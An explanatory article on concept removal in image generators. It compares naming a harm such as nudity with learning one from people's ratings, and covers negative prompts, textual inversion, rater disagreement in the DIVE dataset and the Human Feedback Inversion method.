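# Learning what people object to from their ratings of a model's outputs, rather than from the names of harms

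## What is the difference between naming a harm and rating examples of it?

Concept removal means stopping a generative model, a program that produces images or text on request, from producing a chosen kind of output. Most methods start from a word. A developer who wants an image model to stop making indecent pictures types "nudity", and the software steers each new image away from whatever the model associates with that word. The developer could instead generate 1,000 images, ask people whether each one is acceptable, and use their answers in place of the word.

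Naming a harm and rating examples of it can pick out different pictures. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) raises the case of exposed bodies in a painted masterpiece. The word "nudity" plainly fits, but viewers may well find nothing wrong. Viewers may also object to a clothed figure in a sexual pose, which the word does not fit. The judged category is the set of outputs that raters object to, whether or not any word fits that set.

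### Four routes from a concept to a model

Naming a concept such as "nudity" is the easiest way to specify a harm. The name gets its meaning from the pictures paired with it in the training data, which the developer did not choose and usually cannot inspect.

A written description spells out the harm at greater length, as a word list, a policy or a set of rules. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) print the lists they gave to two existing safety methods. The violence list has four entries ("bleeding", "suffering", "with a gun", "horror"). The nudity list has seventeen, including "Erotic Art", which partly answers the masterpiece question, and "Sexual Orientation", which is hard to defend as something to keep out of pictures. How well a list works depends on how much its writer foresaw. A policy in full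 sentences can state exceptions, but image models handle exceptions badly. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that prompts containing "without" or "no" can produce the unwanted thing more often than prompts with no negation.

The developer can also supply examples that nobody has rated. Pictures contain visual detail that no one has put into words, but nothing in them marks which details matter. A dozen violent images, for example, may share blood, dim lighting and a camera angle. The images also reflect the criteria for harm that a person or program used to select them. For nudity, Shin and colleagues kept 77 generated images that an automatic detector, NudeNet, had scored at 0.75 or higher.

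Words and pictures seem to carry different information. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, built a method that uses both keywords and example pictures to locate the harmful region of an image during generation. Removing the pictures cut the share of acceptable outputs on self-harm prompts from 58.3% to 35.0%, but hardly changed it on harassment prompts. Removing the keywords from the locating step instead cut the share on harassment prompts from 63.3% to 40.0%. Averaged over seven kinds of harm, the share was 65.0% with keywords alone, 65.7% with pictures alone and 73.6% with both. Each kind had only 60 prompts, so the figures for single harms are rough.

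The last route is to ask people to rate outputs. A person can judge one output with a yes or no or a score, or rank several. Ratings supply a contrast that a set of examples lacks. Two pictures with much the same content can get opposite ratings, which helps locate the boundary between what people accept and what they object to. Kim and colleagues' method, Human Feedback Inversion (HFI), learns a new "word" from images weighted by such ratings.

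Ratings still depend on words, however, because raters answer a question that somebody wrote. For nudity, Kim and colleagues gave raters a written guideline to count uncovered genitals or female breasts as nudity in any situation, which presumably includes the masterpiece. On that point, the ratings reflected the written rule.

### How text guides an image model

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. In training, developers take an image, mix in random noise $\epsilon$, and have a network predict that noise from the mixture $x_t$ and an encoded caption $c$. They adjust the network's weights to shrink the squared error

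$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) \rVert^2,$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes part of the predicted noise, and repeats, often for 30 to 50 steps. The encoded caption is an input at every step. Cross-attention layers inside the network match each word against each patch of the image, so that "glasses" comes to bear on the patch where a face is forming. Stable Diffusion, the openly available model on which much of this research runs, does all this on a compressed version of the picture and expands it at the end.

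To strengthen the caption's influence, most systems use classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they discard the caption at random for some of the examples, so a single network learns to predict noise both with a caption and without one. At generation time they combine the two predictions:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing).$$

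Here $\varnothing$ is the empty caption and $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. The expression equals $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)]$, which starts from the captioned prediction and moves it further in the direction in which the caption changed it. At $w = 0$ the guidance is off. Kil and colleagues run Stable Diffusion at a setting equivalent to $w = 6.5$, so the caption's effect is multiplied by 7.5. Stronger guidance makes the samples less varied, since they cluster around the most typical cases.

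The slot that holds the empty caption can hold other text. If a user puts a description of something unwanted there, the formula becomes

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, p_+) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, p_-),$$

with $p_+$ the ordinary prompt and $p_-$ the negative prompt. The minus sign pushes the image away from $p_-$. This is the simplest form of concept removal, and it changes nothing in the model itself.

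A negative prompt works by subtracting one prediction from another, so it does not always keep out what it names. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, traced when each word takes effect over 30 steps of image generation. In a picture of a woman, "glasses" in the ordinary prompt settled on the face within the first four steps, but "glasses" in the negative prompt reached it only at the eighth, because there is nothing to cancel until a face exists. Applying the negative prompt during only the first three steps could even add glasses to a picture that would otherwise have had none.

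Newer image models often predict a velocity from noise towards the image instead of predicting the noise. *VSF* (2025), a paper on negative guidance, gives the same formula for these models, with velocity in place of noise. Ko and colleagues report that plain negative prompting can work less well in fast models such as FLUX-schnell, which they run for only four steps, because the two predictions can be too far apart.

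### Why a vector can stand where there is no word

The formula does not require $p_-$ to be a word, and the network never receives letters. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) describes how software converts a prompt into numbers. The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed dictionary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers the model learned in training. A text encoder combines these embeddings into the code that guides the image. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, that code consists of 77 vectors of 768 numbers each.

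The dictionary contains a finite number of embeddings, but the encoder can process any vector in the continuous embedding space in the same way. So a developer can add a new token, freeze the rest of the model, and search for the embedding that makes the model produce a given set of pictures. Gal and colleagues call this search textual inversion and run it on three to five images. The learned token, written $v^*$, works in a sentence like any other word and can also go into the negative slot.

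They also compared the learned token with written descriptions. Paid workers looked at four pictures of an object and tried to describe it well enough for an artist to recreate it, once in at most 12 words and once in at most 30. The learned token reproduced the objects more closely than captions of either length, according to both an automatic similarity measure and rankings by people. Some of the objects, such as a mug in the shape of a skull, are hard to put into words. But success with objects that each have a particular look does not settle whether one vector can represent indecency, a category whose boundary is disputed.

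In a closer demonstration, they learned a new token to replace the word "doctor" from a small, deliberately diverse set of pictures. Because the token took its meaning from the pictures they chose, the model then drew doctors of more varied apparent sex and ethnicity.

Kil and colleagues doubt that one vector is enough to represent a broad harm. They say "sexual content" covers naked bodies, sexual acts and suggestive poses, which one embedding combines into a single signal. When they averaged the separate groups in their method into one direction, the share of acceptable outputs fell from 73.6% to 67.6%. This drop may overstate the problem for learned tokens, because an average of word embeddings is cruder than an embedding found by search. But a single learned token still has to represent the whole harm with one vector.

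### The counterpart in a language model

Language models also begin with token embeddings, and most of the work on steering them acts further in. As the text passes through the network, each layer computes vectors that represent the context so far. These are the model's activations. The running vector that one layer hands on to the next is the residual stream, and each layer adds to it:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

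The attention step, Attn, draws in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. Because every part contributes by addition, someone outside the model can add a vector too. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) points out that one can read, replace or add to the activations at a chosen layer and leave the rest of the computation unchanged. A vector added this way to shift the model's behaviour is called a steering vector. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that its effect still varies with the context, since the later layers process the sum and not the vector alone.

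### Three claims that are easy to confuse

*SELECT* (2025), a paper on erasing concepts from image models, describes two basic tests for such methods, which measure how far the target concept disappears and how well everything else survives. Neither test measures faithfulness, which is how closely the outputs picked out by a learned or named concept match those that people object to. The people consulted must include some whose ratings were not used in training, because a learned vector may only reflect the habits of a few raters.

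*CE-SDWV* (2025), which has a language model write the word list for a harm, warns that an inaccurate representation of a concept leads a method to erase things it should leave or to leave things it should erase. Suppose people object to 400 of the developer's 1,000 images. One method blocks 395 of those 400, but also 300 of the harmless images. A milder method blocks 360 of the 400 and only 20 harmless images. The first method suppresses more, but its decisions agree with people's on 695 images, against 940 for the milder method.

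Even if a learned vector *suppresses more* than a name, that is little evidence of faithfulness, and suppression is hard to measure. Researchers usually count harmful outputs with an automatic classifier, but Kil and colleagues found that common classifiers often label meaningless noise as safe. On one set of 79 adversarial nudity prompts, a weight-editing method called RECE produced no fully explicit images, but 45.6% of its outputs no longer contained a recognisable person. Kil and colleagues therefore use a vision-language model, which reads images and text together, to sort outputs under a written rubric. Its labels agreed with those of human participants 93.0% of the time for sexual content and 70.0% for harassment, so it is a reasonable substitute for people on some harms but an unreliable one on others.

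To show that a learned vector matches people's judgments better than the harm's name does, someone has to collect those judgments. People need to see the outputs that the vector and the name each pick out, including the harmless ones picked out by mistake.

The claim that *the ratings make the difference* needs its own test, because a learned token differs from a word in two ways: a search found it, and people's opinions shaped it. Shin and colleagues tested a search without opinions. They took image models that developers had already fine-tuned to avoid harmful content, and replaced the negative word lists with embeddings learned from unrated harmful images. On adversarial nudity prompts, at the weakest of four fine-tuning settings, the share of outputs that passed as safe rose from 48.4% to 93.7% with one of the two safety methods. The comparison put the words at a disadvantage, because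 the fine-tuning had already taught the models to disregard them. NudeNet also both selected the training images and scored the results, so some of the gain may be agreement with NudeNet. Still, the gain occurred without anyone rating the images. To credit ratings with an improvement, a researcher has to learn a second vector from the same model's images by the same procedure, but without the ratings, and compare the two.

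The question is whether people's ratings of a model's outputs specify a harm more faithfully than words do, and how much of any gain comes from the ratings themselves. The answer depends partly on how disagreement among raters affects the learned concept, and on how well a more careful written description would have done.

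## Where do written categories of harm and people's judgments come apart?

### The words in use

Developers of concept removal methods tend to specify harm very briefly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, use a list of twenty terms that runs from "hate" and "harassment" through "bodily fluids" and "theft" to "brutality" and "cruelty". From this list they learn a direction $d$, a block of numbers the size of an encoded prompt, and add it to every prompt the model receives:

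$$P_c \leftarrow P_c + \beta d.$$

Here $P_c$ is the encoded prompt and $\beta$ sets the strength. Training adjusts $d$ until adding it changes the model's noise prediction the way steering away from the twenty terms would.

Li and colleagues criticise methods that edit particular words in a prompt, because nobody can list every word that might lead to a harmful picture. Their direction does act on prompts that contain none of the twenty terms, but its meaning still comes from what the model associates with those terms. Some of the terms would be odd to ban, since "theft" would cover most heist films. They evaluated the method with two automatic classifiers, and the share of pictures that either one flagged fell from 40% to 12% on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts from real users.

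A method from August 2026 gets by with a single word. Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, keep a library of prohibited concepts, and for nudity the library is {nudity}. During generation their software repeatedly estimates what the finished picture will look like. It then uses CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into comparable vectors, to measure how close the estimate is to the word. The penalty is

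$$\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(z, e_{\text{nudity}}) - 0.19\bigr),$$

where $z$ is the vector for the picture, $e_{\text{nudity}}$ is the vector for the word, and the cosine measures how nearly the two point the same way. If the penalty rises above zero, the software adjusts the encoded prompt and starts the picture again.

Sakurai and colleagues score their results with the NudeNet detector, using nine labels for exposed body parts, including feet, bellies and armpits. An image counts as a failure if the detector confidently assigns any one of these labels, so a picture of a fully dressed person in sandals can fail. The detector therefore uses a different definition of "nudity" from the one the method uses to suppress it. Neither definition matches the guideline Kim and colleagues gave their raters, which was about genitals and female breasts.

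Sakurai and colleagues attribute some of their failures to CLIP, which draws the boundary between prohibited and acceptable content too coarsely, and they suggest richer concept libraries. But when they expanded the library from "nudity" alone to include two cartoon characters and Picasso's style, the share of adversarial prompts that still produced detectable nudity rose from 23% to 34%, and ordinary pictures got noticeably worse. Most of the damage came from adding Picasso's style, so a longer list of harms may not have the same effect.

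Abstract words for harms cause more problems. Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, learn a vector for the opposite of a harm. For an "anti-sexual" vector, they generate pictures with "sexual" as the negative prompt, then search for a vector that makes the model reproduce those pictures without the negative prompt. This works because the model can draw clothed people, but it is much less clear what the opposite of hate would look like. They describe "hate" as abstract and visually diverse, and report that vectors for such concepts made the output safer but damaged image quality more. They therefore kept only "anti-sexual" and "anti-violence" in their final version, hoping that these two underlie the rest. When they added both vectors to SLD, an existing safety method, the share of flagged pictures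 fell in six of seven categories. For hate, it went from 18% to 20%, a change within the margin of error.

The 2025 method doesn't need opposite pictures, because it learns from the words alone. Even so, hate was the only one of the seven categories where a rival method did better, with 13% of its pictures flagged against 17% for the 2025 method.

### Asking 637 people about 1,000 pictures

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built a dataset called DIVE to study how people differ over what is harmful in a generated picture. It contains 1,000 prompt-picture pairs from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find innocent-seeming prompts that made image models produce something unsafe. At least one person had therefore already considered each pair unsafe. Five "policy raters", people trained in a written safety policy, had then rated each pair "safe", "unsafe"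 or "unsure".

Rastogi and colleagues sorted the pairs by topic and kind of harm. Within each combination, they first picked the pairs on which the six opinions were most evenly split, and picked unanimous ones last. They selected 300 sexually explicit pairs, 250 violent ones and 450 under "bias", which covers stereotypes and hate.

They recruited 637 raters online in 30 groups of similar size, formed by crossing two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each rater judged about 50 pairs, and each pair received an average of about 32 ratings, from between 20 and 30 of the groups. The raters were fairly uniform in other respects. They all lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had at least some college education. They had also all opted in to studies with harmful content, which probably excluded the people most upset by such pictures.

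The raters scored each pair twice from 0 ("not at all harmful") to 4 ("completely harmful"), once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. Their overall agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This low agreement must be partly due to the selection of contested pairs. People would presumably agree more often on a random sample of a model's output, most of which would be harmless.

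The wording of the question also affected the scores. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed the same ratings and found that 79% of raters gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves. Nobody told the raters who the "others" were, so their scores for harm to others are partly guesses about strangers. A developer who collects ratings has to choose between the two questions, and asking about harm to others would result in more outputs being judged harmful.

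Rastogi and colleagues tested whether raters' group membership predicted their scores. The table gives each group's average score and the approximate chance that a rater from the first group scores higher than one from the second. A chance of 0.50 would mean no difference.

| Groups compared | Average harm to self | Chance of higher score, self | Average harm to others | Chance of higher score, others |
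|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.08 and 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.33 and 1.24 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 1.20 and 0.77 | 0.57 | 1.35 and 1.15 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 and 44 or over | 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.503 | 1.28 and 1.27 | 0.502 |

With about 32,000 ratings, even the age difference is statistically significant, but it is far too small to matter. The ethnic difference is larger, but knowing that one rater is Black and the other White is still little help in predicting which of them will score a given picture higher.

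Raters within the same demographic group did not agree much with one another either. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement inside each group by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was highest, at 1.38, for Black raters aged 18 to 27, but even their agreement was only 0.33 with one another, compared with 0.24 with outsiders. Most of the disagreement in DIVE is therefore between people of the same age and ethnicity, and most of it would remain even with a separate definition of harm for each demographic group.

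Developers often ask only a few people, so small average differences can still change a verdict. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 bias pairs, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 that the remaining raters would probably have passed. Women flagged between 9 and 14 more pairs than men for each kind of harm.

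Wang and colleagues found little support for the explanation that people react more strongly to pictures of their own group. Women and men differed in how far they separated harm to themselves from harm to others, and this difference stayed almost the same after the researchers removed the 350 sexual and gender-related pairs. The usual pattern reversed for one pair that involved the n-word, where all the Black raters called the picture safe and all the others called it unsafe.

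### Policy raters, classifiers and the trouble with bias

Developers specify harm most carefully in written policies, and DIVE allows a comparison between raters trained on a policy and people without that training. A majority of the policy raters called 24% of the pairs unsafe. Two automatic classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, flagged 34% and 25%. These totals are fairly similar, but the policy raters and both classifiers all flagged the same pair in only 88 of 1,000 cases.

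Rastogi and colleagues compared these verdicts with those of the 637 raters. They took the higher of each rater's two scores, then the most common result for each pair. They counted a miss when that result reached a chosen threshold but the policy raters or the classifier had said "safe". The policy raters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma all had high miss rates on bias. All three had lower rates on explicit pictures, and all but ShieldGemma had lower rates on violent ones. The unanimous verdicts fit this pattern. All three passed 307 of the 450 bias pairs (68%) and jointly flagged 16. Of the 300 explicit pairs, all three passed 115 (38%) and jointly flagged 51.

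Bias is hard to catch with a rule about what a picture contains. The prompts in this part of DIVE include "a group of typical scientists" and "Mexican men". Viewers can object to the choice of certain people, in certain clothes, as the typical case, even if nothing in the picture is objectionable by itself. They have to know the stereotype to notice it. ShieldGemma is also limited by its policies, which cover sexual, violent and dangerous content but do not mention stereotypes. Rastogi and colleagues do not know the policy raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so they cannot tell whether these raters' training or background made the difference.

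These figures depend heavily on how the pairs were chosen. In the original collection of 5,219 pairs, 53% were rated unsafe by a majority of policy raters, compared with 24% in DIVE. The share is lower in DIVE mainly because the selection removed obvious cases. Pairs that all five policy raters had called unsafe made up 44% of the original collection and 5.5% of DIVE.

Removing obvious cases inflates a miss rate. Suppose everyone flags 100 plainly harmful pictures, and ordinary raters object to another 40 that the policy allows. The policy then misses 40 of 140, or 29%. If 90 of the plainly harmful pictures are removed, it misses 40 of 50, or 80%, even though everyone's judgments are the same. The miss rates in DIVE are therefore a poor guide to how often a policy fails in ordinary use. The comparison between kinds of harm is more reliable because Rastogi and colleagues applied the same selection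 rule to each, but it could still be skewed, since they could discard more of the obvious cases for kinds of harm with many contested ones.

The same caution applies to a figure in an earlier report on these data. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) found that in 25% of cases most policy raters called a picture safe and the diverse raters called it unsafe. But the selection had built in some such gap, because between equally split pairs it favoured those where the policy raters' majority contradicted the person who submitted the picture.

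Ordinary people are not always the stricter judges, so the written policy and people's judgments each count some things as harmful that the other leaves out. In the 2024 report, the diverse raters saw little harm in many of the violent pictures that the policy raters had flagged. The report also mentions a similar dataset of chatbot conversations, in which trained raters leaned further towards "unsafe" than the crowd did.

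Rastogi and colleagues also tested whether a small vision-language model could reproduce people's ratings from a written description of the rater. The model did the rating task with and without an instruction to judge as, for example, a South Asian woman of a given age. The rank correlation between its scores and those of the people described was 0.02 without the instruction and 0.23 with it, where 1 would be a perfect match. Adding example ratings did not help.

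However, the improvement may have little to do with demographics. The printed prompt with a demographic description also defines 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe, while the plain prompt doesn't define the ends of the scale. A model that has to guess which end is which will do badly. The experiment shows that this model, with only four billion parameters, was a poor substitute for the raters under any of the instructions, but this may not be true of the much larger models now available.

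### Distorted faces, disgust and the wrong picture

Wang and colleagues also analysed the 5,372 optional comments that raters left. The rating form listed violence, sexual content, stereotypes and an open "other" option as reasons for calling a picture harmful, but many comments were about something else. Raters called faces with misplaced features "disturbing", described pictures as gross or sickening, or complained that the picture did not match the prompt. One rater dismissed a distorted face as a mere flaw, while another took the distortion in a different picture as a sign of pain. Raters mentioned fear 233 times. Nearly half of these mentions were about violent content, and the next largest share were about pictures that the commenter had marked as not harmful.

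Raters sometimes agreed that a picture was objectionable but put it in different categories. For "A secretary sitting on the table", raters objected to sexual content in 19 responses and to stereotyping in 18, and they reported no harm in four. A developer who erased only "sexual content" would address about half of the objections to that picture.

Some ratings also reflected the prompt as well as the picture. Raters saw the prompt first and had to click to reveal the image, and some objected to a racist prompt while calling the picture fine. For "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 responses marked the picture as violent, although some raters pointed out that the prompt said paint. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of the picture. Any method that learns from the rated images alone would treat an objection to the prompt as an objection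 to the picture.

The comments are better evidence that such reactions exist than of how often they change a score. Raters commented on only 16.8% of the pairs they judged, a third of them never commented, and they wrote more about pictures they had flagged. To measure the part played by disgust, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o label each comment with the moral concerns it expressed. They found that concern about "purity", which is closely tied to disgust, went with higher harm scores and slightly lower agreement. But the labels are too unreliable for this to be strong evidence. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on Reddit posts that trained people had coded, it found only 20% of the posts about purity, and only 31% of its purity labels were correct.

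These reactions could be part of the harm or noise in its measurement. The judged category is defined by what people object to, which favours counting them. If people object to a grotesque face and the form has no heading for it, the form is at fault. Disgust in particular seems to be part of what people want to avoid in a gory or degrading picture, so a measure of harm that filtered it out would be hard to defend.

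Someone who asks for a cowboy and gets a road sign has received a bad picture, but the mismatch harms nobody unless it misrepresents a group of people. Distortion falls somewhere between mismatch and harm. Researchers could help to classify it by showing raters the same scene with the rendering faults repaired and checking whether they still object. If they don't, a concept learned from the original ratings would partly represent bad drawing. Applying that concept might then seem to reduce violence when it only corrected distorted faces.

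Wang and colleagues recommend asking about quality and harm in separate questions, although they doubt that raters can fully separate the two. They also expect many of these complaints to fade as image models improve. Those that remain may deserve special attention, because a model that keeps drawing one group of people badly arguably harms that group.

### Whether people can say why they object

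Comments of this kind reveal why people made a judgment only if people know why they made it. *Thinking Too Much*, a 1991 paper by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, describes an experiment in which students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with an expert ranking. Among students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler argue that people come up with reasons that are easy to put into words, and then adjust their preferences to fit. A 1993 follow-up by Wilson and other colleagues did not rely on experts, who may be a poor standard for what students enjoy. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice some weeks later.

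Some researchers who study "moral dumbfounding" make a similar claim about moral judgments. In an unpublished manuscript from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described interviews with 30 students about cases such as a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with no bad consequences. Many students ran out of reasons but still condemned the acts. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman objected in 2015 that many people do have a reason, because they don't believe that no harm will follow. Once they allowed for this, they found almost no dumbfounding. Cillian McHugh and colleagues found it again in 2017, at rates that depended on how they defined it. If Haidt and his co-authors are right, some of what ratings record could never be turned into a written rule by asking raters to explain themselves, whereas Royzman and his co-authors' findings suggest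 that patient questioning might recover most of it. None of these experiments used generated pictures, where a rater may be reacting to a detail too small to have a name.

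## How are ratings of images turned into a learned token?

Human Feedback Inversion (HFI) learns a concept from people's ratings of pictures, without asking them to explain those ratings. Kim and colleagues generate pictures of a concept, have people rate some of them, and train a small network to predict how people would rate the rest. They then search for the embedding of a new word that makes the image model reproduce the pictures with the highest scores. They did this for nudity, bleeding and the styles of the painters Vincent van Gogh, Leonid Afremov and Edward Hopper. A living artist might want a model to stop imitating them, and the limits of a style are at least as hard to define as those of a harm.

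### Generating the pictures

The pictures come from Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model that the developer wants to make safe. For nudity, Kim and colleagues made 100 prompts by combining ten openings, such as "a photo of" and "a dark photo of", with ten phrases, such as "nudity", "a naked body" and "a sexy man". They give inconsistent figures for the number of pictures, both 100 and 1,000 per prompt, but a total of 1,000 (ten per prompt) would match what they did for each painter.

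Learning a token for a painter's style required more varied prompts. When Kim and colleagues asked for a Van Gogh with no other instructions, about half of the pictures featured *The Starry Night*, and a token learned from them might have represented that painting rather than his style. They therefore had ChatGPT write 50 prompts for watercolours, mosaics, woodcuts, portraits and so on in a given painter's style, and generated 20 pictures from each prompt.

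The prompts also limit what the token can mean. Every picture starts from a prompt that names the concept or comes close to it, so nobody rates the objectionable pictures that the model makes from innocent prompts, which were the focus of the DIVE collection. Ratings can narrow a named category by marking pictures in it that people accept, but they can widen it only a little, through prompts like "a sexy man", which sometimes produce a clothed figure that the word "nudity" would not fit.

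### Collecting the ratings

For nudity, raters looked at one picture at a time and could tick any of five labels, or none. A written guideline explained each label.

| Label | When it applies | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed Body Parts | Genitals, anus or female breasts are visible | Nudity |
| Covered Body Parts – Not Safe | The same parts are partly covered, but the context is improper or sexual | Nudity |
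| Covered Body Parts – Somewhat Safe | The same parts are partly covered in an accepted setting, such as a beach | Not nudity |
| Safe for Children | Nothing in the picture has a sexual connotation | Not nudity |
| Weird, Low Quality | The picture is blurred, odd or impossible to classify | Discarded |

Raters had the most discretion over partly covered bodies. They had to consider the setting and any "sexual meaning or nuance", but the guideline did not list poses or garments. It included artworks as an acceptable setting, but only for partial coverage. The ratings can therefore add information beyond the word "nudity" mainly for images of partly covered bodies.

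The fifth label partly addresses the problems that distorted pictures caused in DIVE. Kim and colleagues added it because many pictures from these prompts were blurry or unrecognisable, and they discarded every picture that received it. This should keep some badly drawn pictures from affecting the learned concept. However, the label also covers pictures that are merely unusual, so they may have discarded some that people objected to.

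Five people gave 650 responses on 450 different pictures within three hours. Each response took 10 to 15 seconds, for a total of roughly two to three hours of work. Each participant received about $5, so the nudity labels would have cost around $25.

Kim and colleagues collected rankings where they thought no clear guideline was possible. Raters ordered five pictures at a time and could mark any unrecognisable one with an X. They ranked pictures for a painter by resemblance to the painter's style, and pictures for bleeding by harmfulness. Fifteen people supplied 40 rankings per painter. Each ranking took 20 to 25 seconds, so each style required roughly a quarter of an hour of work.

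Kim and colleagues say in one place that people ranked 200 pictures per painter, and in another that they ranked 400. Forty rankings of five pictures each cover at most 200 pictures but yield 400 pairs, so the larger figure may be a count of pairs.

Kim and colleagues told raters who did not know a painter to rank the pictures by their own aesthetic preference. They did show reference images, but they had picked these at random from pictures with the painter's name in the caption, so some could be photographs of the painter's face. The resulting data therefore mix how pretty a picture is with how much it looks like, for example, a Hopper. They do not report how often raters used their own preference, though it probably happened less with Van Gogh than with the less famous Afremov.

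### From a few hundred ratings to a score for every picture

People rated fewer than half of the 1,000 pictures. To score the rest, Kim and colleagues train a reward model, a small network that predicts the score people would give. CLIP turns each picture into an embedding, and a couple of network layers turn the embedding into a single number, $r(x)$. The name "reward" comes from work in which a high score marks a good output, but in HFI a high reward means that the picture shows more of the unwanted concept.

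For the yes-or-no labels, training minimises the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[(r(x) - y)^2\right],$$

where $x$ is a picture, $y$ is 1 if the rater's label counts as nudity and 0 if it does not, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all ratings. If three out of five people label a picture as nudity, the score with the smallest error is 0.6. The model thus learns to estimate what share of people would say yes. It learns nothing about how strongly they object.

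Rankings have no such labels to predict, so Kim and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The chance that a rater puts picture $i$ above picture $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\bigl(r(x_i) - r(x_j)\bigr) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x_i) - r(x_j))}}.$$

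The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

A ranking of $M$ pictures contains $\binom{M}{2} = M(M-1)/2$ pairs, so five pictures yield ten. Training minimises the average loss over the pairs,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{M}{2}} \sum_{(x^+,\,x^-)} \log \sigma\bigl(r(x^+) - r(x^-)\bigr),$$

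where $x^+$ is the picture in each pair that the rater placed higher and $x^-$ is the other one. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the order that the rater chose.

Suppose the reward model scores the picture the rater ranked higher at 1.2 and the other at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the rater's order is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$, and the loss for the pair is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If the rater had chosen the opposite order, its predicted probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The correction to the scores is proportional to the predicted probability of the order the rater did not choose, so a surprising answer moves the scores nearly three times as much as the expected one (0.73 against 0.27).

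The 400 pairs for each painter come from only 40 rankings of five pictures. The ten pairs from one ranking all reflect the same person's judgment, so a careless rater spoils all ten.

It is hard to tell how well these reward models predict people's judgments. For nudity, Kim and colleagues compared theirs with the NudeNet detector and obtained an AUROC of 0.882. If we randomly pick one picture that NudeNet counts as nude and one that it doesn't, the reward model gives the first a higher score about 88% of the time. They take the remaining gap as a sign that human judgment differs from the detector's. This is plausible, but some of the gap could be the reward model's own mistakes, and they report no test on held-out human ratings.

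The squared-error approach comes from *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* by Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), and they did run such a test. They wanted Stable Diffusion to get colours, counts and backgrounds right, as in "two green dogs on the table". Two people labelled pictures from a set of 27,528 as good or bad matches for their prompts, and the reward model learned from about 23,000 of them. For prompts with unfamiliar objects, it correctly predicted about 80% of the time which of two new pictures people would prefer, which was better than CLIP's measure of how well a picture fits a text. Accuracy fell when Lee and colleagues halved the number of pictures per prompt.

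A model for one concept should need less data than a model for thousands of prompts. Still, HFI uses only a few hundred pictures, and judging whether a half-dressed figure is indecent is much harder than judging whether a picture contains two dogs. Lee and colleagues suggested rankings for more subjective material such as art, and Kim and colleagues later used rankings.

### From scores to a token

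The last step is a modified form of textual inversion. In the original version, Gal and colleagues look for

$$v^* = \arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_v) \rVert^2\right].$$

This is the same squared error that developers minimise when they first train an image model. Here $\arg\min_v$ means the value of $v$ that makes the error smallest, $t$ is the noise level, and $c_v$ is the encoded form of a short sentence containing the new word. At each step, the software picks a picture, a noise level and a sentence such as "a photo of a $v$", and uses the frozen network to predict the noise. It then adjusts $v$ slightly to reduce the prediction error. The search starts from the embedding of an ordinary word for the thing in the pictures, such as "cat", and takes 5,000 steps, or about two hours on 2022 hardware.

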